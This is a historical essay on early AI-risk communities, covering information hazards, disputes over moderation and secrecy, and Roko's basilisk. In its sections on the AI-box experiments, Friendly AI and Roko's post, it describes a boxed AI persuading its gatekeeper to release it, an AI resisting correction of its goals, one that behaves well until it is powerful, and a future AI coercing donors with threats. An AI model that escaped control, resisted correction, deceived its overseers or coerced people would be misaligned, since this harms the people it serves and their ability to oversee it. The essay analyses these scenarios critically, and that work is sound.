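# Internal Disputes and the Handling of Hazardous Information in Early AI Risk Research Communities

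## The groups involved and what an information hazard is

Before risk from advanced artificial intelligence became an established field of research, members of a few small organisations and internet forums did much of the thinking about it. Many of them knew one another, and they argued about which research to do, who should run their institutions, and whether some ideas were too dangerous to publish. People argued for years about two decisions. In 2010, the founder of the forum LessWrong deleted a user's post about a hypothetical future AI and banned the topic for five years. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would keep most of its research results private. Much of the vocabulary for these disputes comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading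 true information will cause harm.

### The organisations and forums

The oldest of the forums was the Extropians email list, which *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) dates to 1991. In 1988 Max More, a British émigré in California, and Tom Morrow had published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine about using technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. They later founded the Extropy Institute, which ran the list. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the institute to 1992, so the list may be slightly older. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. The movement had little money at the time. Ordinary membership of the institute cost 30 dollars a year in the United States, and More later remarked, in a comment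 on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that all this happened before the organisations that grew out of the movement received millions from Silicon Valley.

Traffic on the list rose and fell. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded figures showing only 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June of that year, and remarked on how quiet the list had become. One folder of the *Extropians* archive, apparently for August 2000, holds 1,633 messages. The list matters to later events mostly because of who read it. Bostrom remembers the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg among its more thoughtful regulars, and More names Bostrom himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky as participants. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a Wikipedia list of members that also includes Wei Dai, later a prominent contributor on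 LessWrong. These people had joined a culture promoted to those "bold enough to challenge entrenched dogmas", in More's words. Some of them later had to decide whether such a culture could have forbidden topics.

In September 1999 Yudkowsky asked the list, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, who had founded institutes of this kind, where their first money came from, how they found volunteers and when they incorporated. He told readers not to take his questions as a promise. The next year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with funding from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first purpose was to speed up the development of AI, but Yudkowsky came to worry that a superintelligent system could endanger humanity, and the institute concentrated on that danger after it began operating in Silicon Valley in 2005. From 2006 it organised the Singularity Summit conferences, at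 first in cooperation with Stanford University and with money from the investor Peter Thiel. It was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web domain and the Summit, and the following month it became MIRI. Larger sums arrived later. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about 2.1 million dollars over two years in 2019 and a further 7.7 million over two years in 2020, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, gave several million dollars' worth of that cryptocurrency in 2021.

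Soon after founding the institute, Yudkowsky started a mailing list called SL4, short for "shock level four". Level four was the top of a scale he had devised for how radical a picture of future technology a person could consider without alarm. The institute's early ideas first received regular criticism on the list.

Bostrom took a more academic route. In 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make such ideas respectable and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. In November 2005 he established the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, within the Faculty of Philosophy and what became the Oxford Martin School. He directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff included Sandberg, from the Extropians list, and the philosopher Toby Ord. Between 2008 and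 2010 it produced 22 journal articles and 34 chapters in academic volumes. Its largest funders included the insurer Amlin, Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, which also supported MIRI, recommended up to about £13.4 million for FHI over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring.

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. Hanson and Yudkowsky became the blog's main writers in November 2006, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong, a new community site. Those essays, which readers call the Sequences, became the site's core texts. They cover subjects from probability theory to the dangers of AI, and the people who gathered around them came to call themselves rationalists. Reader surveys drew 1,636 responses in 2013 and 3,060 in 2016, which gives a rough idea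 of the active readership, though the surveys counted only those who chose to answer.

Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute, founded the last of these groups, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in 2012 with Julia Galef and others. They wanted to teach people in person the habits of thought described on LessWrong. CFAR ran workshops from Berkeley, where MIRI also had its offices, and the two organisations shared people and events.

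Yudkowsky held several roles that larger institutions usually separate. He founded the Singularity Institute and led its early research, wrote the forum's central essays, and moderated the forum. He hoped that some of its readers would donate to the institute. A quarter of the readers who answered the 2013 survey had discovered LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel-length fan fiction he was publishing online, which he also used to solicit donations for CFAR. This arrangement is common when a founder starts everything himself, and there is nothing sinister in it. But it meant that a user who thought Yudkowsky had misjudged a post had to argue the point on his site, to readers he had attracted, in a dispute that could affect his institute's reputation.

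### Bostrom's definition and typology

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A draft that a web archive captured in December 2009 already contains this definition (Bostrom, 2009), so Bostrom's typology of harmful knowledge was online before the LessWrong dispute began.

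The definition covers only true information. A false rumour that a safe drug causes cancer can do great damage, but it is not an information hazard, and the usual remedy of correcting the error does not work against accurate facts. Bostrom also excludes commands. A dictator who tells his army to invade does harm by speaking, but the harm does not come from anything his listeners learn. A hazard is always a hazard to somebody. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the information is a hazard to the criminal but not to the public.

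Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to suppress it. Bostrom lists ways information can cause harm, but explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits. In many cases, he writes, the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist. People who use the term often overlook these caveats. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards* was written to clear up misconceptions about the term among rationalists and followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

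Bostrom sorts hazards in two ways at once. One classification concerns how the information travels, and has six modes.

| Mode | What creates the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen |
| Idea | A general thought, even without the details | The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb |
| Attention | Notice drawn to something already public | Constant talk of defending against viruses, which suggests to an attacker that viruses are worth trying |
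| Template | A model that others copy | A bad role model whose habits rub off on the people around him |
| Signalling | What an act or statement implies about the person behind it | A scholar who loses standing by working on a topic that attracts cranks |
| Evocation | The manner in which someone expresses the content | A vivid account that stirs up feelings which dry prose would leave alone |

Of these, attention hazards come up most often in the later disputes, because they answer a common objection to secrecy, that discussing an idea already in print can do no more harm. Bostrom argues that it can. A person who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from and limited time to search through them, so anyone who points to the few effective ones shortens his search. The signalling example is also relevant to these groups, because speculation about superintelligent machines in the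 early 2000s was plainly a subject that attracted cranks. Bostrom says able researchers may avoid such subjects, or may protect themselves with more formalism and expensive apparatus than the problem needs.

The other classification groups hazards by their effect. Bostrom begins with adversarial risks, where information strengthens an enemy or a competitor. The other groups are damage to social norms and markets, harm through irrationality and error, harm to states of mind and activities that people value, failures and misuse of computer systems, and harm from technological development. His examples range widely, from nuclear weapons to the used-car market (where buyers suspect that sellers know about hidden faults) to televised football matches that Bostrom's father recorded as treats for the evening and Bostrom's grandfather spoiled by hinting at the result.

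Bostrom's scheme is more complex than the contrast popular summaries often draw between harm that a malicious person does with the information and unintended harm to whoever learns it. That contrast is useful, but his adversarial group also includes cases without malice, such as the rival job applicant who knew more and got the job. Much unintended harm also falls on people who never learn the information, as when a discovery in physics leads decades later to a weapon.

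### Three motives for silence

When a moderator deletes a post or a research institute declines to publish, onlookers have to guess the motive. Three motives recur in these groups' disputes.

One kind of information hazard harms the person who learns the information. Bostrom's closest category is the psychological reaction hazard, in which information causes sadness, disappointment or some other bad effect in the person who receives it. He describes a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news reaches her before she dies, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. Bostrom also points out that a blackmailer has no power over his victim until she learns of the threat to reveal incriminating material. Some readers feared that the 2010 LessWrong post posed a similar hazard, although whether its argument could work at all is a separate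 question.

The second motive is capability hazard, the risk that a published idea will help others build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Bostrom covers this under development hazards, and his discussion of military research shows the reasoning. A country that invents a weapon also produces information that its enemies may steal, copy or infer, so it may face the same weapon in the next war. If secrets also leak faster the further ahead the leader gets, racing forward brings little lasting advantage and gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner. The leader may then do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. A small AI safety group has even less reason to expect to stay ahead, since a better-funded laboratory could put its ideas to use first. However, secrecy also keeps the result from outside researchers who might have found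 a mistake in it or used it to make systems safer.

Bostrom also describes an embarrassment hazard, which he defines as distress or reputational damage from the disclosure of embarrassing facts about oneself. He thinks the stakes can be very large, and attributes the length of the Vietnam and Afghan wars partly to leaders' reluctance to admit defeat. Avoiding embarrassment is not always a bad motive for secrecy. He cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts of their meetings would be published. Staff at a small institute may likewise speak more frankly in private. But an organisation that withholds embarrassing information about itself benefits from its own decision.

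The three are easy to confuse, partly because people usually call the first two by the same name. The wiki entry of the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for technical research, gives as examples of an "infohazard" both a formula for easy cold fusion in a garage and an idea that causes great mental harm. Each kind calls for different treatment. A warning label may be enough for an upsetting idea, since a reader can decide not to look (although deciding well requires some notion of what the idea is). A warning label on a weapon design is useless or worse, because the reader who ignores it is the one to worry about. If the real problem is embarrassment, neither secrecy nor a label is obviously right, and someone outside the organisation should probably look at the facts.

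People can have more than one motive for withholding information. A post that frightens some readers may also make the forum look ridiculous, and a moderator who deletes it has both reasons to do so, even if he doesn't mention both. An outsider can infer very little from the deletion alone about which reason led him to act. Similarly, a research institute may publish little because its results are dangerous or because they are disappointing.

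### Why hazard claims are hard to check

Someone who says that a document is too dangerous to publish cannot prove it publicly without releasing the document. Doubters can reasonably ask for proof even though he can reasonably refuse to give it, and each side will find the other's behaviour suspicious.

As long as the information stays secret and nothing bad happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy prevented a disaster or was pointless. Publishing the information would provide some evidence, but it would also cause the harm if the fear was justified. The public can therefore test such claims mainly when the information has leaked.

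Bostrom takes the case for suspicion seriously. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status and insiders use it for personal advancement. An insider may then sincerely overrate the danger of openness. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders "often have reason for skepticism when insiders insist" on protection from scrutiny. He also thinks scholars are biased in favour of their own field, and one possible response he describes is to have less prejudiced outsiders help decide which research to promote or impede. For a hazard claim, the equivalent would be a reviewer who sees the material in confidence and reports only a verdict. That helps if the doubters trust the reviewer, but a qualified reviewer with no ties to either side was hard to find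 in such a small, interconnected community.

None of this shows that a given hazard claim is false, and a sceptic who has not seen the material is also guessing. But an outsider can check whether the person making the claim names the kind of harm and the people at risk, whether he applies the same rule to material that flatters him, and whether the secrecy extends to matters unrelated to the supposed danger, such as pay or complaints.

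Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may, ironically, be an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and each convenient exception could weaken them. The AI Alignment Forum entry warns that some information may be dangerous, but also that controlling it too tightly has its own dangers. It tells contributors to use its tag for discussing the phenomenon, "Not for actual Information Hazards themselves". The rule is sensible, but it means that people debating how to handle hazards largely lack the cases that would test their views.

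### The Streisand effect

An attempt to hide information can draw more attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 to remove an aerial photograph of her Malibu house from a public archive of the California coastline. After she sued, a great many people looked at the picture, which few had seen before.

Bostrom describes the same mechanism without using the name. A person who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable and put more effort into finding and exploring it, so in his typology the censor has created an attention hazard. Secrets also attract people for reasons that have little to do with their content. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret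 Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

A forum moderator who leaves a hazardous post up exposes its readers to the hazard, but deleting it shows everyone else that the moderator thought it worth deleting. Deletion is most dangerous when it is easy to notice and copies survive elsewhere, as they usually do online. Explaining the deletion draws more attention to the post, while refusing to explain it invites readers to imagine something worse. Bostrom's list of responses includes several that involve no ban, such as doing less research on the subject, choosing a safer format for it, and providing more information where the danger comes from incomplete knowledge.

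The effect is less certain than its fame suggests. Bostrom claims only that "clumsy" suppression often backfires, and the well-known examples are necessarily cases where suppression failed. When a moderator quietly removes a post that nobody copied, the public doesn't hear about it, so there is no good way to count how often suppression works.

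## Mailing lists and the first research agenda, 1999–2010

### A private list for reaching the singularity

In April 1999, a year before he founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones. He announced it to the Extropians on 5 April in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which included the list's charter. The charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", apparently a mistake for 11 April, which was a Sunday and is the date given in the announcement.

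The members were to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". Nothing in the charter suggests that a machine smarter than its makers might be dangerous to them. Yudkowsky excluded philosophy, ethics and morality from the list, along with the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to discuss these topics back to the Extropians. Members could cite an ethical principle only briefly, and only against a specific proposal for immediate action.

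Yudkowsky wanted his list to address three complaints about the Extropians list: it had too little practical discussion, its members lacked the resources to do anything, and too many posts were bad. He wanted internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers to join, and he approved each member himself. He admitted that his standards were not "fair". Singularitarians had plenty of intelligence but little money, so he expected to relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. Other applicants had to show him a proposed first post, a link proving that he should be begging them to join, or a short account of themselves that named any known Singularitarians or Extropians who could vouch for them.

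Restricting the membership also allowed people to discuss "semi-private issues". Members were to treat any post not marked as public as semi-confidential, which meant not quoting it or even discussing its ideas with friends, and Yudkowsky said he would remove anyone who publicised such posts. He reasoned that people might want to share a bright idea without giving it away entirely, or to mention their income or where they lived. He told them to use encryption for truly proprietary information. He also allowed any topic too sensitive for public discussion, but did not explain what such a topic might be. These rules look more like the discretion of people who hoped to start companies than a theory of information hazards, although Yudkowsky did sign his emails with a notice that, unless otherwise specified, he was not telling readers everything he thought he knew.

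Yudkowsky disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians and called his idea of the list "only one opinion". He said members could object to a post by naming its logical or factual error, and he encouraged third parties to state which side was right so that the correct party could stop arguing without seeming to concede. This procedure needs third parties whom both sides accept, and a later dispute on SL4 broke down for lack of them.

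### From speed to safety

In his early writings, Yudkowsky gave two main reasons to build a superintelligence quickly. It could save some of the people who were dying every day, and he feared that someone would build weapons with molecular nanotechnology first. He was not much worried about the AI itself. He reconstructed his reasoning in a series of autobiographical essays in 2008. He had thought that if there was a true morality, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover it and act on it, and that if there was none, nothing mattered and humanity would lose nothing by trying.

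By his own account, no single event changed his mind. He began to work on an AI's goals around the time the institute started, as a precaution in case no objective morality existed for the machine to find. As he worked out more carefully what this precaution would require, he gradually lost faith in the original plan. He eventually concluded that intelligence is the ability to steer the world towards some outcome, and that this ability does not make the outcome good. He had been ready to build a machine that might have killed everyone, and it shook him that nothing in nature would have stopped him. He wrote these recollections while teaching readers to notice their own errors, so they may be neater than the events, but the published texts do change in the order he describes.

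The first of them is *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work that the institute put online in 2001. Yudkowsky still expected and wanted a self-improving AI, but he now proposed to give it a single top-level goal, Friendliness, from which it would derive all its other goals. It would value its own survival, for example, only as a means of being Friendly.

Programmers cannot write down what Friendliness is without making mistakes, and a machine that takes their description as final will defend the mistakes. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat the description as evidence about the goal. Suppose a programmer tells the AI that an action is good, then says he spoke carelessly. An AI that took his words as the definition of good would have a reason to resist the correction, since accepting it would lead the AI to do less of what it now values. If it instead treated his words as evidence about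 something it doesn't fully know, the correction would be better evidence. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to examine what had caused its goals, so that it could recognise a typing error or a programmer's prejudice as something that should not have shaped them.

This idea addresses a real problem, but it leaves open what the evidence is supposed to show. If the AI is to look behind the programmers' words for what they really meant, someone must still define what counts as really meaning something and explain why a handful of programmers should be the people whose meaning matters.

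Yudkowsky took up that question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with a man who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The man chooses box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this the man's volition. The paper proposes an AI that would predict the volition of humanity, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the predicted wishes where they agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or the prediction was too uncertain.

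Yudkowsky had several reasons for choosing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the AI's target over a list of good things. A list would fix the morality of 2004 in place forever, and he thought people of any earlier century would have made a terrible mistake by doing the same. It would also give everyone a motive to fight over who wrote it. If the AI consulted all of humanity, the programmers would have less power to hijack the future and other people would have less reason to stop them. He presented CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else. As a precaution, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who could veto the predicted result but not alter it.

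Two objections are hard to answer. Human wishes may not converge, however much people learn, in which case the AI would do very little or the designers would have to decide how much agreement is enough. The result also depends on choices made outside the procedure, such as whose wishes count at the start and which version of "more the people they wished to be" the AI should use. Yudkowsky knew that he had not written a specification. He thought the hardest technical problem was giving a self-modifying AI any stable goal that would not wipe out humanity, and he warned that debating what the goal should be was a temptation because it was more fun than solving that problem. He considered the essay out of date almost as soon as he published it, but people continued to discuss CEV for years. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko used CEV as the setting for the argument that led to the forum's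 best-known ban.

By 2004 the institute's research agenda had more or less reversed. The concern in 1999 had been that nobody was building AI quickly enough. Now it was that somebody might build one before anyone knew how to specify its goals, and that publishing a good idea about AI might help them do it.

### The AI-box experiments and early secrecy

Some members of SL4 thought an easier way to be safe was to keep the AI on an isolated computer, let it communicate only by text, and never let it out. Yudkowsky replied that the security system would include a human, and that a superintelligence could persuade a human to let it out. When others said they could not imagine being persuaded, he offered to play the AI.

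Under the rules, one person played the AI and the other the gatekeeper, and they talked over a text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and did not have to answer the AI player's arguments. The AI player could lie, but could not offer the gatekeeper real money or anything else outside the game. The AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily agreed to release the AI. Afterwards, both would announce the result but not reveal what they had said.

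In 2002 Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both let him out. In 2008 he disclosed three more games, played after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Justin Corwin, another member of SL4, ran his own experiments and published a partial transcript.

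Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts because he expected readers to say that the winning argument would never have worked on them and to go on believing in the box, not because he thought the transcripts were dangerous. This worry about hindsight is sensible, and a secret argument does make it harder to feel safe, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out what happened. He may have found a general weakness in human gatekeepers, or only something that worked on Russell and McFadzean in a game with little at stake. The two losses suggest that the method was less reliable when the gatekeeper had thousands of dollars to lose. The games show that a person who is certain he would never open the box cannot rely on that certainty, but they provide little evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in to an actual AI when the consequences were real.

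Access to the work also narrowed. Yudkowsky wrote an essay for the SL4 wiki on how to become a programmer of "seed AI", meaning AI that improves itself. He asked for exceptional ability and a commitment to humanity as a whole, and suggested that most people who wanted to help would do more good in other ways, such as donating. His practice on publication was mixed. *Creating Friendly AI* and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* were free to read, and the institute had sponsored an open-source programming language, Flare, which it later dropped.

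### The ban on Richard Loosemore

The best-documented fight on SL4 had nothing to do with dangerous ideas. It started with a question about a bank teller.

In the spring of 2006 Yudkowsky posted part of a chapter he had written for a book that Bostrom was co-editing. It described an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85 per cent chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

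Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI and cognitive science, disagreed on 3 May in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006). He argued that in ordinary conversation, a person who hears the two options side by side takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. On that reading, the students' answer is reasonable. He reposted the argument that August in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (Loosemore, 2006).

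Loosemore saw that a second experiment presented a difficulty. One group of students had estimated the chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and another had estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher figures, although neither group had seen the other's question and so could not have read anything into the contrast between the two. Loosemore suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, while the second assumed that the earthquake would cause a flood and estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. He said that this was only a possible explanation and needed testing, though someone might already have tested it. His larger concern was AI research, where he warned that designers who think of human thought as bad probability calculation may overlook mechanisms more powerful than that.

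In *Re*, a message dated 25 August, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that researchers had disproved the first suggestion long ago and that Loosemore should read the literature. Loosemore had described his own mistake on a related problem, which asked which sequence of red and green results was likeliest. He had looked at the proportions of the colours and failed to notice that one sequence was shorter. He offered this as evidence that something subtler than stupidity was going on. Yudkowsky answered that both the result and this interpretation were standard. The first chapters of any book on the subject, he said, explain that people judge by how typical a thing looks, which is often useful but sometimes produces errors.

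Loosemore had also appealed to his background, saying that he had discussed these issues at length with the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Tom Ormerod, and to a lesser extent with Nick Chater, and that he had extensively analyzed Philip Johnson-Laird's work in 1987. Yudkowsky looked up two of the names, found no papers on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore did not know which field they were arguing about. He wrote that he would not accuse Loosemore of "bluffing", because Loosemore could not pretend to know a field he had never heard of.

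Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the narrow question, but not by as much as his tone implied. Tversky and Kahneman had tried a version in which the first option read that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57 per cent still made the error. Loosemore's reading therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it may explain some of it, since 57 per cent is well below 85 per cent. Psychologists including Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer had published a related objection in 1999. Loosemore's idea was neither new nor foolish, and a reply explaining the "whether or not" result would have been more useful to the list than an instruction to go away and read.

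In late August Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4, and soon afterwards he told the list to stop discussing the matter. The two men have never agreed on the reason for the ban. Yudkowsky later wrote that Loosemore had claimed to be an experienced cognitive science researcher who knew the literature on the fallacy thoroughly, and that this was plainly untrue. Loosemore says he had offered to accept the verdict of an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose. He says Yudkowsky banned him only after that offer, and quoted him out of context to make him look dishonest.

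The argument resumed in 2012, when Loosemore commented under a critique of the institute by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He called the institute a "cult-like community" that suppressed dissent, and said its supporters had brought up the ban against him for six years. His most recent example involved Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director. On 7 April Loosemore had complained on Facebook that all his comments in a LessWrong thread were "relegated to the trash" less than a day after Yudkowsky took an interest in it. Muehlhauser replied that nobody had removed anything. Readers had voted the comments down, and by default the site collapsed any comment scoring below minus three, though readers could still click to open it. Muehlhauser called Loosemore's description "misleading to the point of being dishonest", and compared it to the dishonesty for which,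 he said, Yudkowsky had banned Loosemore from SL4.

Loosemore answered that a crowd can censor as well as a moderator can, as when members of a legislature shout down a colleague. He also objected that Muehlhauser had reproduced the exchange without the part in which Loosemore gave evidence about the offer of arbitration. Muehlhauser was right about how the site worked, and "relegated to the trash" was a poor description of it. But he treated the 2006 charge of dishonesty as established, although only Loosemore's opponent had ruled on it. In the message of 25 August, Yudkowsky had accused Loosemore of ignorance and expressly declined to accuse him of anything worse.

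Several other LessWrong users who had followed the dispute on SL4 or read the archive thought Yudkowsky was right about the psychology but wrong to impose the ban. One objected that no party to a quarrel should have the power to expel the other. Another thought that asking for an adjudicator in a scientific argument was itself obnoxious. A former member who had watched the dispute said that Loosemore was undiplomatic but plainly no troll, and that traffic on SL4 fell for months afterwards, probably because people were disgusted. Someone replied that people also leave lists because they are tired of drama. To rebut the charge that the community suppressed dissent, readers pointed to Karnofsky's critique, which they had voted up enthusiastically. Loosemore said they had done so because Karnofsky controlled money the institute wanted. That might explain the staff's behaviour, but it does not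 explain well why hundreds of readers who did not work there voted for the critique.

### Ben Goertzel's case for building in the open

After the ban, Ben Goertzel started a new list, and many members of SL4 moved to it. Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind, and in the late 2000s he was the Singularity Institute's director of research. In 2008, with some support from the institute, he launched OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based partly on code from his company, Novamente. The institute was therefore helping to publish the code of a project that, by the reasoning of the institute's founder, would be dangerous if it succeeded.

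Goertzel addressed the contradiction in an October 2010 blog essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The scary idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a special guarantee of its Friendliness would very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody at the institute had written out a rigorous argument for this, so he assembled one from conversations and scattered writings. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an approximate copy of them might soon turn into something worthless. An AGI might also improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. The argument concluded that only a design proved Friendly in advance would be safe.

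He accepted the first step but thought it irrelevant, because nobody picks minds at random, and a person who builds an AGI and raises it among people is aiming at a small and familiar region of possible minds. He doubted that values are so fragile, because human values have changed enormously over the centuries without losing everything that matters. He thought a sudden leap in intelligence was possible, but not from the first crude systems, which he expected researchers to study for some time. He also thought that Friendliness probably could not be proved for any system that had to act in the real world. His alternative was to build early AGIs with roughly childlike abilities, observe how their ethics developed, and base a theory on those experiments. He wanted this done in public so that more people could find the faults and no small group would control the result. Earlier that year he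 had also proposed a simpler variant of CEV, which would combine people's actual values and leave out most of the speculation about what they would want if they were wiser.

Yudkowsky had already published answers to much of this. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that losing even one component of human values could ruin the rest. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. In his chapter on AI in Bostrom's book, he replied to the idea of raising an AGI like a child. He argued that a machine trained to make people smile would do so by pleasing them while it was weak, because it had no other way. Once powerful, it might find that tiny pictures of smiling faces served just as well. The experimenter would see only good behaviour until he could no longer correct the machine.

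I find it hard to see how Goertzel's programme could have met this last argument with experiments alone, because the argument casts doubt on experiments with weak systems. But his complaint about the missing proof was fair, since the institute was asking other researchers to stop, or at least wait, based on a case that outsiders had to piece together from blog posts. The two sides disagreed about secrecy because they disagreed about how suddenly powerful AGI would come. If it comes gradually, openness lets many people correct its faults along the way, but if it comes suddenly, openness mainly helps whoever is least careful to get there first. OpenCog never became capable enough to settle the disagreement.

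### The end of SL4

By 2011 hardly anyone was using SL4. On 13 March Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who belonged to both SL4 and LessWrong, suggested formally closing the list and preserving its archive. Responses were mixed and muted. In a second email he compared SL4's traffic with that of its successors and found that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active. He waited a month for further discussion, saw only spam, and unsubscribed.

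When Branwen raised the subject on LessWrong, former members recalled good things about SL4, including Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky and Corwin's reports on the AI-box games. Branwen complained that the list had lacked moderation and links between discussions, and that people repeated themselves endlessly. One reader had posted his comments on Overcoming Bias instead because he thought the small inconvenience of subscribing to a mailing list would put off the people he wanted to reach. SL4 is remembered for a ban, but although Yudkowsky could remove a person, neither he nor anyone else had a routine way to deal with a bad post. On LessWrong, readers could vote bad posts down and moderators could delete them.

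Wei Dai offered to put the archive somewhere permanent. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original files some years earlier but received no answer. Dai's website now hosts a copy of the messages, including those from August 2006.

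## Roko's post of July 2010 and why its argument fails

On 23 July 2010 Roko, a prolific and respected LessWrong user, published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He suggested that a well-intentioned future AI that did a great deal of good might still punish people who had known how much depended on it and had not given enough money to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know the argument only from retellings. Two accounts quote its central paragraph: *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, and an entry in the friendlier Alignment Forum wiki. They disagree about how seriously forum members took the idea but agree on most of what Roko wrote.

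A commenter compared the idea to an image in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" that kills people who look at it. In early 2011, another user called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile with the deadly stare.

### The argument as posted

The day before, Roko had written about people who think that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else. He asked how they could give everything they had to that cause without guilt about neglecting the people they loved. The second post offered a way to ease this burden, but also raised a new worry for the same people. Written out as premises, with some help from the RationalWiki article, the worry goes like this:

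1. People will one day build a superintelligence that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the predicted wishes of a wiser humanity.
2. This AI would want to have existed sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
3. Donations to work on existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future) make the AI's arrival earlier or more likely. The AI therefore has an interest in how much people gave in the past.
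4. The AI will be able to work out who knew about the risk and how much they gave. It will also be able to punish them, or to punish accurate simulations of them if they have died.
5. Some people alive now can foresee all this, and they would give more if they expected punishment for giving less.

If all five are true, the AI benefits, even before it exists, from a policy of punishing ungenerous donors. Roko concluded that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their entire disposable income. The future might be delightful for people who had ignored the problem and a living hell for many of those who had worked on it, perhaps the less generous half. Someone who had never heard of the problem would be safe, because a threat cannot influence a person who doesn't know about it. Roko also thought that giving more out of fear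 would make matters worse, since it would show the AI that threats worked on that donor. He conceded that the punishment was "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an AI adding up benefits and harms might accept the suffering of a few donors to save many more lives.

Roko offered the trick in the title as a way out. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A person who buys a lottery ticket therefore wins in some branch. Roko reasoned that if this person has firmly resolved to donate his winnings, he has kept his side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

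### An argument against building the AI

Roko thought he had found a fault in CEV, and he did not want readers to give in to the threat and donate. He wrote in the comments that CEV's designers should replace it with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". Another commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the Singularity Institute's gates than to increase donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side.

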